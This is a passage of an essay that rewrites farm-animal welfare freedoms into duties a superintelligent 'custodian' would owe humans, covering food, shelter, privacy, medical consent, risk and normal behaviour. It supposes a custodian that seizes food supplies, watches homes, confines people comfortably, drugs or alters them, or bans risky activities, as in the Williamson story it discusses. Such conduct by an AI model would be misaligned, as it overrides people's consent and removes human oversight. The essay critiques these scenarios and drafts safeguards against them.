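A custodian should follow the same order but drop the phrase "for reasons beyond their control", which would let it withhold food from a man who had gambled away his wages. A poor state may feel it has to ration help in this way, but a custodian with plenty of food has no reason to, and it should not decide who deserves to eat.

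Self-reliance has drawbacks, since small farms can fail and a custodian would probably grow food more cheaply and safely than people could. City dwellers already rely on others for food, but they usually buy from competing suppliers, under laws they have some power to change. A single custodian would remove both protections. People could partly restore them by running several food businesses that the custodian does not control.

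A more awkward objection is that a superintelligence could seize the farms or secretly infect the crops. No clause can prevent this. Independent supplies still help, because the custodian would have to attack something people possess, and people are more likely to notice and resist that than a delay in deliveries. The supplies would also give people time to respond if the custodian broke down.

The rewritten duty could read:

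*Everyone can always get safe water and enough varied food for full health, of kinds they find acceptable. The custodian attaches no conditions to either. Adults may refuse them for any reason, including protest, and the custodian may not feed them against their will or alter their appetite or taste without their consent. People keep enough land, water, seed, tools and stores to feed themselves without the custodian.*

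The general clause on incapacity would still apply. Parents would decide for young children, and human courts could intervene if a parent starved a child. On these terms, freedom from hunger and thirst carries over to humans if it is reworded, because guaranteeing that people are never hungry or thirsty is dangerous for them.

### A town of 10,000

Humanitarian agencies have already worked out what large numbers of people need to stay alive. Sphere (2026), a network that aid workers started in 1997, publishes the best-known minimum standards for disaster relief. Its latest full handbook, from 2018, allows each person 2,100 kilocalories of food and 15 litres of water a day, and 3.5 square metres of covered floor space. The short 2026 edition also allows each person 450 grams of soap a month for washing themselves and their clothes.

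The table applies these figures to a town of 10,000. It adds two other European minimums for space, one set by the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee for shared prison cells and one set by the EU's 2008 directive on pigs.

| Minimum | Per head | For 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy (Sphere) | 2,100 kilocalories a day | 21 million kilocalories a day, or about 6 tonnes of grain |
| Water (Sphere) | 15 litres a day | 150,000 litres a day |
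| Soap (Sphere) | 450 grams a month | 4.5 tonnes a month |
| Covered floor space (Sphere) | 3.5 m² | 35,000 m² |
| Shared prison cell (Council of Europe) | 4 m² | 40,000 m² |
| Fattening pig of 85 to 110 kg (EU) | 0.65 m² | 6,500 m² |

The quantities are small. A day's grain, six tonnes, fits on one lorry, and the floor space needed equals the area of five football pitches. A 90-day grain reserve, which would make it much easier for the town to disagree with its custodian, would be 540 tonnes.

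A disaster survivor gets more than five times as much room as a pig but, oddly, less than a prisoner, whose minimum also excludes the toilet and rises to 6 square metres in a single cell. This gap makes some sense, because prisoners may spend most of the day in their cells, while people in a relief camp can go outside. Aid agencies also have to house many people quickly and with little money. A custodian with ample resources would have no reason to build homes close to any of these minimum sizes.

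The town could meet every figure and still leave its most important questions open. The totals don't specify each person's share. The energy figure is a planning average, so a builder needs more and a toddler less, and 35,000 square metres could mean large houses for some families and tiny rooms for others. The figures also don't specify who shares a room with whom, whether a family can bar its door, how long it may stay, who hears its complaints, or whether people are free to leave the town.

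The Sphere handbook has a separate standard on security of tenure, which protects people from eviction, and includes commitments on taking part in decisions and making complaints. Under Sphere, agencies that cannot meet a minimum should explain why. Shelter Projects, a series of case studies on emergency housing, points out that people often quote 3.5 square metres as the Sphere standard, when it is only a "key indicator" under a broader standard, with guidance notes attached. A custodian that adopted only the numbers would be repeating a common human mistake.

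### Homes that people can change

The farm council's freedom from discomfort corresponds to the second of the Five Domains, the physical environment. Mellor and colleagues define this domain as the largely physical and atmospheric conditions that animals cannot control, including heat, cold, noise, light, smells, flooring and lack of space. They call unpleasant conditions of this kind "unavoidable" because the animal cannot get away from them, as when a pig in an overheated shed can pant but cannot open a vent.

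Under the Five Domains model's definition, the temperature of a flat is not purely a Domain 2 matter if the tenant can control it by opening a window. A custodian can deal with an overheated flat by working out the right temperature and maintaining it, or by giving the tenant the thermostat. Animal keepers mostly have to set the temperature themselves, but giving people control is usually better, since the same person may want a cool bedroom one night and a warm one the next, and may not know why.

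People also make choices about their homes for reasons unrelated to comfort. They paint a wall an ugly colour because a child chose it, or keep a dead parent's lumpy armchair. A custodian that replaced the armchair with a more comfortable one would upset its owner. Locks matter for a similar reason, because they let residents decide who comes in, including friends, relatives and the custodian's machines. People also need to be able to move out, because some problems, such as a hated neighbour, cannot be solved by changing the home.

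Some people want to be uncomfortable, such as winter swimmers and monks who sleep in bare cells. Mellor and colleagues recognise that a lack of natural variation can be a fault in indoor housing, so a permanent 21 degrees might be wrong even for a pig. But a monk may refuse comfort because he thinks it would distract him from God, not because he wants variety, and the custodian could not find out whether he is right by examining his back or measuring his sleep. The duty should therefore let adults live in cold or spartan homes, with limits where the choice endangers children or neighbours.

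### When a comfortable home is a cage

Suppose the custodian gives everyone a beautiful house, watches them constantly and does not let them move away. Courts in England have had to decide whether similar arrangements count as detention, in cases about disabled people who lacked the legal capacity to choose where to live.

The first case involved a man called P, who had cerebral palsy and Down's syndrome, and two sisters with learning disabilities, MIG and MEG. P lived in a staffed bungalow and often went out with a carer. MEG lived in a residential home for adolescents. MIG lived with a foster mother she was devoted to. MIG had never tried to leave by herself, but her carers would have stopped her if she had.

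In *P v Cheshire West and Chester Council and another* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that P and two sisters had all lost their liberty in the legal sense. The judges were unanimous about P and divided four to three about the sisters. Lady Hale, who gave the main judgment, asked whether a person was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. "Leave" meant moving away to live where and with whom one chose, so approved outings did not count. Comfort, good intentions and the person's contentment made no difference.

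This meant that the state had to justify the arrangement and have someone independent check it regularly, not that the carers had done wrong. The three dissenting judges thought that nobody using ordinary language would say that people living happily in a home like MIG's had lost their liberty.

On 2 June 2026, seven UK Supreme Court judges unanimously overruled the court's 2014 decision, for reasons set out in the *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). The ruling took effect at once, and courts must now weigh many factors, including how normal the home is, what the restrictions are for and whether the person objects. Even someone who lacks the legal capacity to choose a home may give "valid consent" to living there if they have a basic awareness of the arrangements and can communicate that they are happy with them.

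The new approach has some merit because it gives weight to the feelings of people whom the law had treated as unable to consent, and keeps some protection for those who cannot make themselves understood. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) reproduces the court's instruction that judges should not infer consent where there is serious doubt. But three charities that took part in the case called the decision "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. Davidson, in *A gilded cage is no longer a cage*, asks whether the new test can tell genuine consent from passive acquiescence. Lower courts also have to work out the role of coercion, the subject of Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’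 of coercion* (2026).

The 2026 test would be a poor one for a custodian, whatever its merits for human carers. A superintelligence could make almost any confinement score well on the factors that the court added. Its purpose would be kind, and its houses would count as normal because everyone would live in one. It could also make the residents content, or raise children who had never thought of moving. The court also objected that the 2014 test ignored limits that come from a person's own condition rather than from other people's restrictions. A custodian might make a similar argument about a desert town where the gates are open but nobody could survive outside without the custodian's deliveries.

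Capable adults who objected would still have a strong case under the 2026 test, but it gives less help to people who have stopped objecting or never began. A drafter should therefore use the 2014 test to decide when a custodian's arrangements need outside scrutiny. That test depends on two facts, supervision and freedom to leave, which people can investigate without measuring anyone's happiness. A resident who can neither move house nor leave custody is in what Lady Hale called a cage, though moving house is the smaller matter.

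### Privacy

Neither the Five Freedoms nor the Five Domains mentions privacy. Close observation usually helps an animal, since a sheep cannot report a sore foot, and keepers have another reason to watch because the Five Domains require evidence. A custodian that applied the same standard to people would want to record their sleep, sweating and facial expressions in every room of the house.

How much the custodian needs to know about people depends largely on how the duty is worded. A duty to keep everyone comfortable requires it to detect discomfort as soon as it arises, including in people who have not complained, so this guarantee erodes privacy even if the custodian has no interest in spying. A duty to give everyone a heater with a dial requires no information about anyone's feelings.

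People who know that the custodian hears everything will be embarrassed, and they will find it hard to plan a protest against it or try out an opinion they are unsure of. The custodian would also learn from its records how best to persuade each person. Removing the microphones might not be enough, because a superintelligence could probably infer a good deal from a household's use of water and electricity. The limit has to cover what the custodian infers as well as what it records.

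Privacy can also lead to deaths. A locked door can keep help from reaching a man who has had a stroke, and it can shield a violent husband. Sphere lists partner violence among the dangers that grow worse in a crisis. A smoke alarm monitors a room all night but reports only smoke. Residents could choose similar devices that call for help after a fall or a scream and keep all other readings inside the home. If someone inside is in danger and cannot call for help, a human court could authorise entry.

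Human rights law treats privacy as separate from liberty, and a custodian's duties should too. A person who is free to leave a house can still object to cameras in the bedroom. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) discusses twin sisters who, under the new test, had not lost their liberty. The judge still had to consider what they were owed under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life and the home.

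A duty on shelter could then read:

*Everyone can have a safe home with room to live comfortably. Residents control its heat, light, noise and furnishings, may make it as uncomfortable as they like if they endanger nobody else, and may move out when they choose. They may lock out anyone, including the custodian. The custodian may not record or infer what happens inside without their consent. It may enter only if someone inside calls for help, if an alarm the residents chose goes off, or if a human court allows it.*

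Freedom from discomfort applies to humans if it is reworded as a duty to offer shelter that residents control. A custodian that guaranteed comfort rather than shelter would be dangerous, because it would have to watch people at home and overrule those who preferred the cold.

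## Health, injury and pain

The farm council's provision for freedom from pain, injury or disease is "prevention or rapid diagnosis and treatment". For people, prevention should be judged separately from diagnosis and treatment. Diagnosis and treatment begin when someone is ill and end when the person recovers or wants to stop. Prevention has no such limits, because any healthy person might fall ill or have an accident, and a custodian could always find something more to prevent.

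The health domain of the Five Domains is wider still. Mellor and colleagues include physical fitness, since weak muscles and bones make an animal easier to injure. They also list genetic selection against inherited defects as a way to keep animals healthy, which in people would be eugenics. In the 2016 provisions, Mellor asks keepers to foster "good muscle tone, posture and cardiorespiratory function". For a horse that means regular exercise, but a custodian with the same duty towards human adults could force them to exercise.

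A custodian that promised freedom from pain, injury and disease could also take shortcuts. It could prevent most injuries by confining people to padded rooms, reduce the number of recorded diseases by no longer testing for them, and end pain by permanently anaesthetising people or killing them.

### The case for a strong duty

People would still benefit greatly from a custodian that was good at medicine. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States. Fifteen conditions account for more than half of this harm, so diagnosing those better could prevent much of it.

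AI systems already outperform doctors in some tests of diagnosis. In October 2026 *Science* published Microsoft's study of one such system, MAI-DxO. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, had described the system's design. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. A doctor or an AI system starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A separate AI program holds the case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. If the file lacks a result, the program makes up a plausible one. Another program accepts the final diagnosis if it would lead to largely the same care as the published one.

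In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays all five doctors on a panel. One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to wasteful tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. An ordinary model suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong answer, while MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests.

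According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of the difficult cases. Doctors scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent.

The doctors were generalists working alone, who in practice would refer many of these patients to specialists. None of the difficult cases involved a healthy patient, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds disease in people who have none. The simulations stopped at the diagnosis, so they did not show whether anyone would get better treatment or live longer. Because each patient was only a file, no patient could refuse a biopsy. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can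 diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the researchers will next test the system on patients in the emergency waiting rooms of a Boston hospital.

Researchers in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which radiologists had AI support. Sánchez reports that AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

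*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in January 2026. Missed cancers, meaning those that came to light before the next screening round or within two years of the last one, were 12 per cent less common with AI support, though chance could explain the difference. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 per cent without it, and false alarms were equally common in both groups.

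The trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel argues that the extra cancers were probably worth finding, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but only longer follow-up could settle it. The answer matters more for a custodian that could screen everyone for every disease daily, because even a small rate of overdiagnosis would then lead to a lot of needless surgery.

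This evidence supports a duty to offer everyone fast diagnosis and treatment, but not a duty to make anyone accept them, because the Swedish women chose to attend their screening appointments.

### Consent and refusal

Doctors normally need a patient's *informed consent* before treating them. The patient must be able to make the decision, must agree freely and must know what the treatment involves, its risks, the alternatives and what is likely to happen without it.

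In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Her obstetrician did not mention a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth, believing that most women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean and that this would not be in their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and the boy suffered severe disabilities.

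The obstetrician withheld information with good intentions, and a custodian might do the same. It would also know far more about each treatment than anyone could take in, so it could not tell patients everything. The court's standard is a workable rule for what to tell them first, and the custodian should answer any further questions truthfully.

A competent adult may refuse treatment for a bad reason or for none, even if death is the likely result. In *Re C*, an English case from 1994, a patient with paranoid schizophrenia in a secure hospital refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg. A surgeon had put the patient's chance of surviving without the operation at about 15 per cent. The patient believed that he had been a great doctor, but the judge found that he understood and believed what the surgeons had told him and could weigh it up. The judge barred the hospital from amputating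 without his written consent, and he survived and kept the leg.

The ruling protected the patient's right to decide about his own leg, and it would have been just as sound if he had died. His survival does not show that he knew better than the surgeon, since outcomes with a 15 per cent chance sometimes happen.

Once an adult has clearly refused, the custodian should still correct factual mistakes and answer questions, but it should leave any further persuasion to human doctors, as with hunger strikers.

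### Children, epidemics and lost capacity

A baby cannot consent to surgery, so its parents decide, within limits. Jehovah's Witnesses believe that the Bible forbids blood transfusions, but courts regularly authorise them for Witnesses' children who might otherwise die. A custodian that disagreed with a child's parents could likewise take its evidence to a human court. Who should decide is less clear for older children. The House of Lords held in *Gillick* (1985) that a child under 16 can consent to treatment if the child understands enough about it, yet English judges have overruled teenagers who refused life-saving care.

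During an epidemic, one person's refusal can endanger others. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine for a man who had refused smallpox vaccination during an outbreak, but nobody vaccinated him by force. New York treated Mary Mallon, a cook who carried typhoid without feeling ill, much more harshly. The city confined her on an island twice, for about 26 years in total. She was a real danger, since she had gone back to cooking under a false name after promising to stop, but her second confinement had no end date and lasted until she died.

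A custodian's duties should let a human health authority isolate people who could spread a serious disease, but only for a fixed period and only if milder measures would fail. Isolation should be limited to serious diseases because any visitor might bring a cold. Milder measures would usually be enough, since a custodian could probably supply quick tests, clean indoor air and deliveries to people who stay at home.

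Some adults leave instructions before they lose the capacity to decide, and the general clause on incapacity requires the custodian to follow them. That can be hard to accept when the person has changed. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy, and imagined that she had earlier signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness. Dworkin thought doctors should respect the refusal because it expressed her view of her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, objected that following it would sacrifice a woman who now enjoys her life to values she no longer remembers.

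English law partly solves this problem, because a written refusal of treatment lapses if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. Human judges could perhaps apply this rule to a patient like Margo if she willingly took her medicine. Since death is irreversible, they would have some reason to favour treatment when her behaviour left them in doubt.

### When the custodian knows better

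A custodian that diagnoses illness far more accurately than patients or their doctors may still have reason to let patients overrule it, because a diagnosis does not settle what to do. Arya Rao, a biomedical informaticist at Harvard Medical School, told Science News that for AI models clinical reasoning "doesn't mean the same thing as moral reasoning".

People do not always prefer the treatment that gives them the best chance of survival. In the 1981 study *Speech and Survival*, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker asked 37 healthy volunteers to imagine having cancer of the larynx. Surgery offered the better chance of survival but would take away their normal voice, while radiation would usually save it. About a fifth of the volunteers preferred radiation. A custodian could estimate the survival rates more accurately, but a singer would still have to decide how many years of life their voice is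 worth.

A superintelligence might be able to predict that too. Healthy people often overestimate how miserable a disability would make them, so the singer could be wrong about life without a voice and the custodian right. That is a good reason to introduce the singer to people who have had the operation, but a weaker reason to operate by force, because force would take away the singer's right to refuse as well as the voice.

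Overriding patients would also make the custodian's mistakes more dangerous, because a single custodian could make the same mistake in every hospital, whereas patients who choose for themselves make different ones. Sánchez describes an earlier AI model that hospitals used to warn of sepsis. Outside researchers found that it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a weakness that routine use had not revealed. A superintelligence would make fewer errors, but people might find them harder to notice.

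Patients who doubt the custodian's advice need human doctors to consult, and those doctors could lose their skills. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI became routine and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study only compared the two periods, so something else may have caused the drop. In a randomised trial, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written cases and doctors who could not scored 74, although the model alone scored 92. Doctors may therefore be poor at judging a custodian's reasoning. They could still check its results, for example by comparing its diagnoses with post-mortems they carry out themselves.

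### The dignity of risk

Robert Perske had worked as a chaplain at a Kansas institution for people with intellectual disabilities. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), whose title uses the standard term of the time, he argued that overprotection harms the people it is meant to help. In Scandinavia he had seen people with intellectual disabilities take ordinary risks in traffic, at work and in relationships. He thought carers who removed every such risk could degrade people, because they took away the chance to learn and implied that the person could not cope.

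The argument applies more strongly to a custodian. Adults who never deal with danger will get worse at judging it, and their poor judgement will then seem to justify more protection.

The obvious reply is that people judge risk badly. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove long distances instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more of them died on the roads over the following year as a result. They chose the more dangerous way to travel because they wanted to be safe, and a custodian that closed the motorways would have saved many of them.

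The custodian could also have told these drivers which was safer, and so corrected their false belief about how to get what they wanted. A mountaineer who knows the death rate and climbs anyway has made no such mistake. Addiction falls in between, because smokers may know the odds and wish they could stop. The custodian can offer them treatment, and can refuse to sell them cigarettes for as long as they have asked it to.

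Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) shows protection taken to an extreme. Robots with a directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm" arrive in a small town and soon do everything for its people, including driving, because human drivers have accidents. They forbid dangerous tools and sports, and they give drugs or brain surgery to people who remain unhappy. Their inventor tries and fails to destroy them. They then operate on his brain, and he becomes cheerful and admires them.

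Readers can use this story to test a directive's wording, though it cannot predict what a superintelligence would do. The robots are following their directive, which tells them to obey people and guard them but doesn't rank the two duties. They always put guarding first. A ban on altering anyone's brain would not have stopped them from locking up the tools. If obedience always came first, people could keep their tools but could also order the robots to hurt a neighbour. The directive would need to put obedience first when the danger falls on the person giving the order, and protection first when it falls on someone else.

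### Which activity a custodian would ban first

Risk researchers measure small chances of death in *micromorts*, a unit that the decision analyst Ronald Howard introduced around 1980. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance. Commonly published figures are about 10 micromorts for a parachute jump, 7 for running a marathon and 5 for a scuba dive. A traveller accumulates one micromort in about 6 miles by motorcycle, 17 on foot, 20 by bicycle or 250 by car. These figures come from different countries and years, so they are only roughly comparable.

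The table applies them to the town of 10,000 people, with invented but plausible amounts of each activity.

| Activity | Micromorts each time | Times a year in the town | Total micromorts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute jump | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Marathon | 7 | 100 | 700 |
| Scuba dive | 5 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 30-mile motorcycle ride | 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 10-mile bicycle ride | 0.5 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
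| 2-mile walk | 0.12 | 1,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 10-mile car journey | 0.04 | 5,000,000 | 200,000 |

A custodian that looked at the danger of each outing would ban parachuting first. If it wanted the fewest deaths overall, it would start with driving, which looks the safest of the seven activities in the second column but kills one person in the town every five years. Banning parachuting would save one life every 500 years and stop 100,000 jumps in that time.

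A custodian with a duty to minimise harm would probably ban smoking first, since it kills about 75,000 people a year in England, or roughly 13 in a town of 10,000. It could then ban cars, motorcycles and wine, and the duty would give it no reason to stop, because some activity would always be the most dangerous one left. It might hesitate to ban walking, because exercise prevents heart disease, but it could require people to exercise on treadmills instead.

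Suppose each adult sets a personal limit on risk, and the custodian keeps count only for people who want it to. One resident allows herself 500 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) a year and uses 400 of them on 40 parachute jumps. Her neighbour, who has two small children, sets his limit at 50. Driving 5,000 miles uses 20, which leaves room for one charity jump at 10, but riding 3,000 miles on his father's old motorcycle would add 500. Either of them may change their limit, and he might ask the custodian to make him wait a month before raising his.

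Under this system the custodian has no reason to ban parachuting. Driving remains a public matter, because a driver cannot accept a risk on behalf of pedestrians, and vehicles cause most of the deaths in the figure for walking. The residents have to agree on speed limits and who may drive. Dangerous hobbies also affect others to some degree, since a parachutist's death would hurt her family, but so would her divorce or emigration, which the law allows.

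### Why people need pain

A custodian that abolished pain would injure the people it was trying to protect. A few people are born unable to feel pain, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes six affected children from three families in northern Pakistan. All had bitten and injured their lips or tongue when small, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had had broken bones or bone infections that adults discovered only later, when they noticed the child limping or not using a limb. The first case the researchers heard of was a boy who performed in the street by pushing knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

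The condition is sometimes less destructive. Doctors have described a Scottish woman, Jo Cameron, who reached her sixties with very little sensitivity to pain and was unusually cheerful and free of anxiety. But she had often cut or burned herself without noticing, and sometimes she discovered a burn only when she smelled her flesh burning.

A custodian could try to replace pain with a harmless alarm. Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated people with leprosy, tried this with patients whose hands and feet had lost feeling. His team built gloves and socks with pressure sensors that set off a sound or light, but patients ignored the warnings when they wanted to finish a job. When the team used electric shocks instead, patients turned the system off before doing anything that would trigger it. Pain works partly because people cannot easily switch it off. Even a substitute that they could not switch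 off would have to be nearly as unpleasant as pain, or people would ignore it and the custodian would have to stop them from injuring themselves.

Pain's usefulness as a warning does not justify leaving people in pain that no longer serves that purpose. Someone with a broken leg in plaster already knows about the injury, and chronic nerve pain may not be a warning of anything. The Lancet Commission on palliative care and pain relief estimated in 2017 that more than 25 million people a year die after serious suffering of the kind that palliative care is meant to ease. Dying patients should be able to have as much relief as they want. Some choose less morphine so they can stay awake with their families.

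A rewritten duty could read:

*Everyone can have prompt diagnosis, treatment and pain relief. The custodian explains the options, including no treatment, and treats adults only with their free consent, which they may withdraw. It may remove hazards that nobody wants and warn people of danger, but may not stop adults from taking risks that fall mainly on themselves. Only a human authority may restrict people to protect others, by the mildest means that work and for a fixed time. The custodian may not reduce anyone's ability to feel pain without consent, or abolish it in a child. People keep doctors and hospitals that can work without the custodian.*

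The general clause on incapacity covers adults who cannot consent, and its exception for emergencies should extend to children. The duties of diagnosis and treatment can then apply to humans if reworded. The duty of prevention can also apply where it means removing unwanted hazards or offering vaccines, but a duty to prevent all harm is dangerous, and so is a promise to end pain.

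## The freedom to express normal behaviour

A custodian could keep people fed, housed and healthy and still leave them with nothing worth doing. The freedom to express normal behaviour addresses the same problem for farm animals. It is hard to rewrite for people because scientists have a fairly good method for finding out what is normal for a pig, but that method fails for humans.

### How keepers find out what is normal

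Keepers who apply this freedom carefully first watch the species, preferably living free, and list everything it does. Biologists call this list an ethogram. The keepers then measure how long the animals spend on each activity and compare this time budget with that of captive animals. Finally, they supply whatever the captive animals need for the missing activities.

In the Edinburgh Pig Park study, which Lawrence and Vigors count among the best-known research on animal welfare, Alex Stolba and David Wood-Gush released commercial pigs into a large enclosure to see how closely they would resemble wild pigs. Although the researchers fed them, the pigs still spent about half the daylight hours rooting and grazing, and sows built nests before giving birth. A pig in a bare pen can do neither, and Stolba and Wood-Gush later designed a pen with places for both.

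A gap between the two time budgets does not always mean something is wrong. Wild pigs also shiver, go hungry and run from wolves, and keepers should not recreate these hardships. Lawrence and Vigors report that some scientists turned away from natural behaviour partly for this reason and tested what animals want instead. In one kind of test, a hen has to push a heavier and heavier door to reach something such as a nest, and the experimenter records when she gives up. This is about as close as anyone can get to asking a hen what matters to her, but a custodian can ask people directly, so it has less need of an ethogram.

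The freedom also became much broader when later versions dropped the word "most". Brambell's committee had disapproved of confining an animal in a way that frustrates "most of the major activities which make up its natural behaviour". Without "most", the wording covers everything the species does, including fighting, so the keeper has to make unwritten exceptions. Farmers and inspectors roughly agree on what these are, but a custodian that made unwritten exceptions for humans would be deciding which parts of human life to leave out.

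### Telos and the teleonome

The philosopher Bernard Rollin explained why normal behaviour should matter even to an animal that is healthy and free of pain. He borrowed Aristotle's word *telos*, meaning purpose, for the nature an animal gets from its genes and expresses in its normal environment. His shorthand was "the pigness of the pig". On this view, a keeper who clips a bird's wings wrongs it even if the clipping doesn't hurt, because flight is central to the bird's nature.

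*The teleonome* (Wilkins, 2026), which Mellor co-wrote, objects that telos names the goal of an animal's life but not the system that pursues it. The paper calls that system the *teleonome*, meaning all the ways of sensing, feeling and acting that natural selection has shaped for survival and reproduction. Teleonomes differ by species, breed, sex, age and individual. A researcher may count a trait as part of the teleonome if it probably helped the animal's ancestors, the motivation behind it still works, and it is a way of detecting or using something that their environment offered. Signs of stress or injury in animals that cannot express the trait strengthen the case for including it.

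The teleonome improves on a list of behaviours because it connects agency with what the surroundings make possible. Wilkins describes a hen in a barren cage that can choose between two perch heights but cannot dustbathe, nest or explore the ground, all of which it has strong drives to do. A custodian could make the same mistake by offering people a thousand television channels but no work.

The idea would go wrong if it were applied to people unchanged. Wilkins holds that agency matters because it lets an animal use its evolved capabilities, and that choice is not good in itself. But a woman may want to choose her own job even if the custodian could find one that suited her abilities better. And if the goals of life are survival and reproduction, a nun fails by forgoing children and a volunteer firefighter fails by risking his life. A drafter would make this mistake by turning the teleonome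 into a duty. Wilkins avoids it by using the teleonome only as a description, limiting the paper's welfare proposals to other animals, and treating the choice of which behaviours a keeper should enable as an ethical question.

A keeper can also easily satisfy any duty based on an animal's nature by changing that nature. Rollin accepted in principle that breeders might remove a drive that farm life frustrates, if the animals then suffered less. Wilkins urges extreme caution, because traits are closely connected and the damage might take generations to show. With humans, a more serious objection than side effects is that a custodian could fulfil its duty by narrowing the range of behaviour the freedom protects. For example, it could breed people without curiosity and then let them do everything they were inclined to do.

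### A human time budget

If a custodian applied the keepers' method to people anyway, it would find much of the data in one paper. *The global human day* (Fajzel, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) combines time-use surveys and employment statistics from more than 140 countries to estimate how the average human spends 24 hours. The average includes babies and the very old.

| Activity | Hours a day |
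|---|---|
| Sleep and rest in bed | 9.1 |
| Screens, reading, games, socialising, doing nothing | 4.6 |
| Meals | 1.6 |
| Washing, dressing and grooming | 1.1 |
| Preparing food | 0.9 |
| Travel | 0.9 |
| Growing and collecting food | 0.7 |
| Cleaning and tidying | 0.7 |
| Everything else, including school, childcare, manufacturing and trade | 4.4 |

Hardly anyone's day matches this average. The 44 minutes of farming, for example, combines farmers who work in the fields all day with office workers who never do. Growing and collecting food takes more than an hour a day per person in low-income countries and less than five minutes in high-income ones. People in the richest countries spend about an hour and a half more a day on leisure and meals combined than people in the poorest.

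Humans lived by hunting and gathering for most of their history, so a custodian might prefer foragers as its baseline. In 1964 the anthropologist Richard Lee recorded the work of a camp of Ju/'hoansi foragers at Dobe, in what is now Botswana, for four weeks. Adults spent about 17 hours a week getting food, a figure that made foragers famous for their leisure. But when Lee added toolmaking and housework, such as cooking and fetching firewood, the total rose to about 42 hours, excluding childcare. Fajzel and colleagues put the working week of today's global labour force at 41 hours, excluding most housework. Lee's foragers probably had more free time than most workers now, though four weeks at one camp is weak evidence about the species as a whole.

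The next table applies these baselines to the town of 10,000, and assumes for the foragers that 6,000 residents are working adults.

| Baseline | Hours the town spends getting food each day | What the custodian must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ju/'hoansi camp, 1964 | About 15,000 | Land for hunting and gathering |
| Low-income country | More than 10,000 | Fields, seed and tools for many households |
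| World average | About 7,300 | Some of everything, in a mixture few towns resemble |
| High-income country | Fewer than 850 | Shops, and more time for screens, friends and hobbies |

By the standard in the first row, the town would need 100,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Portugal, because foragers in the drier parts of Africa have needed something like ten square kilometres each. By the standard in the last row, the custodian could meet its duty with a supermarket and a broadband connection. In both cases the residents would be living normally by the standard the custodian had picked, but they would have had no say in the choice.

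Fajzel and colleagues found that meals, grooming, travel and food preparation, which together fill 4.5 hours a day, take about the same time in rich countries as in poor ones. Fajzel and Galbraith (2026), in *Global time use for human-Earth system interactions*, add that the employed share of the world's population has stayed at about 40 per cent over time. A stable average is not a need, so a custodian should not take such constants for the core of human nature. People with cars seem to travel further rather than spend less time travelling, and it would be absurd to make someone who works at home go out for 54 minutes a day to match the average travel time.

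### A species without a wild type

The Edinburgh researchers could compare their pigs with wild boar, but humans have no wild counterpart. Foragers cannot serve as one because they have histories of their own, including centuries of trade with farmers and herders in many places. They also differ from one another, with some living on seal meat and others largely on nuts.

Better records would not settle what counts as normal human behaviour, because people keep inventing new ways to live. A human ethogram drawn up 10,000 years ago would not have included reading, and a custodian that restricted people to it would have prevented reading from developing. A custodian that fixed the list today would likewise prevent behaviours people have not yet invented. A custodian also could not update the list by observation once it was in charge, because it would see only how people behave in custody.

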